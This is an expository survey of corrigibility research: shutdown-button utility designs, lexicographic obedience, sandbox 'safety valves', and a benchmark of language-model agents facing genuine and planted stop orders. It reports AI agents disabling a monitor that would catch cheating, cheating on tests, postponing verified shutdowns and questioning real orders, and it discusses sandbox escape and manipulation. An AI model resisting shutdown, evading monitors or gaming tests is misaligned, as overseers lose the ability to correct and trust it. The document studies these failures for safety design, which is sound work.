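A timer can stop an agent whatever its goals are, but an agent whose goals favour staying on has a reason to look for a way round the timer. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that give an agent no such reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

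- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it creates new agents or changes itself.

The repair condition makes some self-protection part of corrigibility. An agent that leaves its stop receiver broken is as hard to stop as one that broke the receiver on purpose. JPL's spacecraft do something similar to what the condition requires when they swap radio parts until a command gets through.

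Soares and colleagues left repair out of their formal version, which concerns only a shutdown button and has five requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its task. Much later work aims to meet these five requirements, so it can succeed with an agent that never repairs its own off switch.

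Suppose an agent maintains the pumps at a waterworks. After a power failure, it should restart itself and the pumps. If the failure damaged one of its two receivers for stop orders, it should repair the receiver or report the damage. If it later reads a log file in which an intruder has planted an order to shut down, it should keep working. But if the duty engineer notices that a pump is overheating and sends a signed order to stop, the agent should obey, even if it has repairs left to do.

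### Penalties and compensation

Soares and colleagues think that deducting points whenever the agent deceives its operators or blocks the shutdown button is generally unsatisfactory. An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended still gains if they fail to notice the difference, so the penalty gives it a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

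Another remedy is to compensate the agent for being shut down. If the pump agent expects to earn 100 points by running all night, the designer makes shutdown worth 100 points too. In general, the agent's score is its ordinary task score, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the score is U_S + f, where U_S rewards shutting down properly and

f = E[U_N if the button is not pressed] − E[U_S if it is pressed].

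Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any task score merely to change the chance that someone presses the button. But it also will not give up any score to keep its shutdown behaviour working. If repairing the damaged receiver would take a minute away from pumping, the agent leaves it broken, because the compensation covers whatever it loses if someone presses the button.

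The compensation also gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it earns 5 points on average. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average score with the button unpressed is 10. The compensation gives the agent that same average when the button is pressed, so it gets 10 points however the coin lands.

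### Ranking obedience above the task

Suppose the designer of the pump agent awards 1,000 points for obeying a stop order and 100 for each repair. With 12 repairs left, ignoring the order earns 1,200 points and forfeits 1,000, so the agent gains 200 by continuing. A bonus of 2,000 would fail in the same way once 21 repairs were waiting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which has no limit. An infinite bonus would also fail. Infinity plus 100 is no more than infinity plus 5, so an agent that obeyed its operator would score good and bad work the same.

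They propose a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the operator's order, and considers the task only to break ties. It therefore complies whether 12 repairs are waiting or 12 million. The agent should rank being off higher if the operator has told it to stop, and being on higher if not, since an agent that always valued being off would try to get itself switched off.

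Benavoli and colleagues prove that this ranking meets their requirements for shutdown, but they leave how to build it to future work. They also explain why an agent may fail to learn the ranking from examples of people's choices. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns to prefer whichever state people chose more often.

Their model also assumes the operator's order is known, whereas the pump agent has to judge whether an order is genuine. Suppose the top rank gives one point for stopping on a genuine order and one for staying on otherwise. An uncertain agent then stops when it thinks an order is more likely genuine than forged. If the designer makes missing a genuine order count nine times as much as stopping on a forged one, the agent stops whenever it thinks the order has more than a 10% chance of being genuine. Unfinished work can't shift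 that threshold, but a forger can stop the agent by making an order look 11% likely to be genuine.

Strict priority also makes it hard to limit how much the agent does to maintain its receiver. If the top rank covers every order the engineer sends, including those that never arrive, the agent has a reason to mend the receiver. It also has a reason to keep testing it, because each test slightly improves its chance of obeying, and no amount of pumping can outweigh that improvement. Soares and colleagues had warned of this when they rejected the idea that an agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs".

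*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gets a similar ranking from ordinary finite weights by capping the reward for the task. If no task can earn more than 500 points, a bonus of 1,000 for obedience always outweighs the task reward. The agent's five objectives, in order of priority, are waiting for a person's approval before it acts, leaving the off switch as usable as before, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that in a single decision the best policy is always to wait for approval, and extends the result to a series of decisions by an agent that has learned its objectives imperfectly, but reports no experiments.

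The extension covers only very impatient agents. It requires the safety margin of each protected objective to exceed

2W × γ ÷ (1 − γ),

where W is the sum of all the weights, with the task's multiplied by its cap, and γ, as in Q-learning, sets how much later rewards count. The margin for avoiding irreversible changes is at most that objective's own weight. W is more than four times that weight, because three other objectives have larger ones. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent that values the next step at less than a ninth of the present one could hardly plan a night's maintenance.

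After the power failure, this agent would wait for someone to approve restarting the pumps, so the waterworks would need either a separate fixed mechanism to restart them or a person on call. The formula for the off switch also penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. The agent would incur the same penalty for raising a receiver's reliability from 20% to 100% as for sabotaging one so that its reliability fell from 100% to 20%. Penalising only reductions would remove the penalty for repairs, but would still give the agent no reason to make them.

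Nayebi considers attackers who rewrite the agent. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, because such a method would solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish, and no program can do this in every case. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible. But an attacker can defeat this design without altering the agent, by forging orders. The model does not include forged orders, and the agent treats any answer as coming from its overseer.

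### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's theorems imply that an agent that can rank any two outcomes will often prefer either to keep running or to be shut down. Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. A pump agent trained this way would rather make six repairs than five before a shutdown on Tuesday. It would have no preference between either of these outcomes and making 20 repairs before a shutdown on Friday, so it would have no reason to delay Tuesday's shutdown.

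Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid mazes, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Their training reward falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game. As Thorstad describes the work, they scored each agent on how many coins it collected, as a share of the most possible in a game of that length, and on its neutrality between lengths:

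neutrality = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the chance that the agent chooses each length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

Thorstad objects that neutrality between short and long games can greatly reduce what an agent collects. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 1,000. An ordinary agent plays the long game and collects 1,000, while a perfectly neutral agent picks at random and averages about 500. The coin score doesn't measure this loss because it compares the agent only with others whose games lasted as long. The objection is strongest where people want an agent to prolong its own operation, as with a maintenance agent.

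Whether the pump agent would prepare for a power failure depends on what the designer counts as the end of its life. If a power failure counts, the agent has no reason to keep a backup battery charged, since the battery only makes a longer life more likely. If only a stop order counts, a power failure wastes part of the agent's life without shortening it, so the agent has a reason to guard against one. The designer could also count only genuine stop orders. A forged order would then be a hazard like a power failure, and the agent would have a reason to resist it, as well as any genuine order that it mistook for a forgery.

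Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent that plans separately for each length of time it might run treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. It may therefore spend effort preparing for a time when it should be off.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson proposes a way to turn almost any existing goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. The designer lets the agent freely refuse any update, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing updates in other ways. The agent predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates, and it receives that prediction as its reward for choosing the action, whether or not it actually refuses. Because refusing earns no extra reward, a small bonus for accepting is enough to make the agent prefer to accept.

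For example, a robot has to cross a room, and a tile on its route may trigger a shutdown order. A button to one side disables the order but takes time to reach. The numbers below, including the bonus of 0.1, are illustrative.

| The robot's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight across and refuse any shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight across and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
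| Disable the order first, refuse any other | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the order first, accept any other | 8 | 8.1 |

The change makes the second row the best choice. All the planning happens in the prediction. The robot receives the reward as soon as it chooses, before the action has any effect, and gives no weight to later rewards, so a shutdown a minute later takes away no reward that affects its choice.

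Hudson proves that the new goal makes the agent accept updates and perform as well as it would under the original goal until someone requests an update. The proof covers original goals that place no value on the agent keeping them. An extension covers agents that build other agents, provided the designer can list the actions that create agents that don't accept updates.

One of Hudson's experiments closely resembles the waterworks case. In a grid maze, an agent could disable either of two shutdown signals, one sent through an official channel and the other through an unofficial one. It was meant to disable only the unofficial signal. Agents trained with the new goal did this at a high rate. Other agents almost never did, even when training rewarded them for accepting updates or forced them to accept.

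Hudson also gave the new goal to three language models as a written instruction. The models took programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that their goal was to pass and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the new goal, they disabled it in 1% of cases, though they still cheated about 92% of the time.

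Under this goal, the pump agent would restart after the power failure because its prediction includes the night's work. It would have a reason to block the order in the log file, which did not come through an official channel, and it would obey the engineer. But it would not repair the damaged receiver. Its reward is calculated as if it refuses all orders, so a working receiver does not increase that reward. Hudson notes a related weakness: the goal does not discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so does not reduce its reward. Leaving a receiver broken is one way to do this. If the intruder has stolen the engineer's signing key, the agent also obeys the forged order, because it arrives through the official channel.

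### An agent that wants to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an idea that other researchers had also explored: making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a dangerous ability can get out. For instance, it might open for an AI that solves hard puzzles about how people think, or one that gets a particular web page visited. The shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox, and the outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it.

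An AI without dangerous abilities does its work because it cannot reach the button that switches it off. One skilled enough to manipulate people can reach the button, and it switches itself off before manipulating anyone.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI, but acknowledges that it assumes a lot. The proof requires that every dangerous set of abilities include a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers test an AI with roughly that lesser set before they build a more capable one. That AI must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption looks weakest because, as Conitzer points out, a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. People might also come to depend on an AI that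 works for years before it reaches the button.

The goal of being shut down suits a laboratory testing a new model much better than a waterworks. The power failure would satisfy the pump agent's goal, and the agent would have no reason to check the signature on a stop order. It would repair a broken off switch so that it could switch itself off. Soares and colleagues identified a worse danger. An agent that values shutdown too highly and cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

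### Genuine and planted orders in tests

Today's language-model agents face the same choices as the pump agent. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven of them respond. They inserted a stop order partway through recordings of agents doing programming and command-line work, then recorded what each model did next. In the main tests, a model could ask for a check of the order's digital signature before it decided. In an earlier set, the order was plain text and no check was available. They also planted stop orders, which a model should have ignored, in data files, program code and database results that it read during a task. These tests had no signature check either.

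The table gives results for a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop when ordered, with signature check | Did not stop when ordered, without check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
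| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models could not verify stop orders, those that were best at obeying the operator were mostly also the easiest for a forger to stop. Without verification, Fable 5 stopped for only one planted order, but it also failed to stop for almost a quarter of the operator's orders. When it could verify the operator's orders, it obeyed all of them. This looks more like reasonable suspicion than resistance to shutdown, though Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the planted orders with verification available.

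In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the noncompliant responses came after the check had confirmed the order. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. The pump agent could fail in the same way at dawn. In other responses, the agent questioned whether the order was real, often without using the check. Sometimes an agent was warned that the budget was nearly used up and ordered to stop, but took the warning as a reason to work faster.

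Each test measures only how a model responds to one order, so a model that persuaded its operator never to give an order would score as perfectly obedient.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. It says Claude should generally put this above its own ethical judgement during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken values without knowing it. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere.

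OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in late 2025, allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and lists self-preservation and evading shutdown among the aims that the model must not adopt for their own sake. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the developer who builds a product, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Text in files, web pages and tool output has no authority by default, so the pump agent should treat the order in the log file as information about the file and carry on working.

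Both documents rank obeying a legitimate stop above completing the task, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, but they do so in prose that a model has to interpret. Neither can guarantee behaviour, because a developer still has to train the model to follow the text.

### Thieves and abusive operators

An agent that yields to whoever holds the controls will yield to a thief who has stolen them, or to a lawful operator who uses them to harm people. Hudson acknowledges that corrigibility would let someone change an AI's goal from one that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can do harm on balance. The paper's guarantee of benefit depends on an overseer who stops the agent whenever its work is likely to make things worse, which an abusive operator would not do.

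One reply is that accepting correction does not require obeying every order. The pump agent can refuse to poison the water and still let the person who asked for it switch the agent off. Such an agent is much less useful to an abuser than an obedient one, and refusing does not help it keep running against anyone's will. Anthropic's constitution takes this approach. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining.

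An agent's refusals protect people from a thief who can only give it orders, but a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. An agent that resisted retraining might prevent that, but it would have to tell a thief's training from its developer's, using the same values that the developer may be trying to correct. If those values are badly wrong, the agent is especially likely to mistake a legitimate repair for an attack.

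Another reply is to require stronger proof for a change of goals than for a stop, because people can reverse a stop by restarting the agent. The pump agent could accept a stop from any engineer on duty but new goals only with signatures from several people in different departments. This would prevent a single thief or corrupt manager from changing the goals, but not an organisation whose leaders all agree on the abuse.

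For that case, Hudson suggests external limits on who may send updates and what the updates may contain, set through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. These limits depend on a government or regulator willing to prevent the abuse. Where there is none, an agent that resisted its operators might do some good, but only if its values were sound, and people would have no dependable way to check those values or to stop the agent if they were not.
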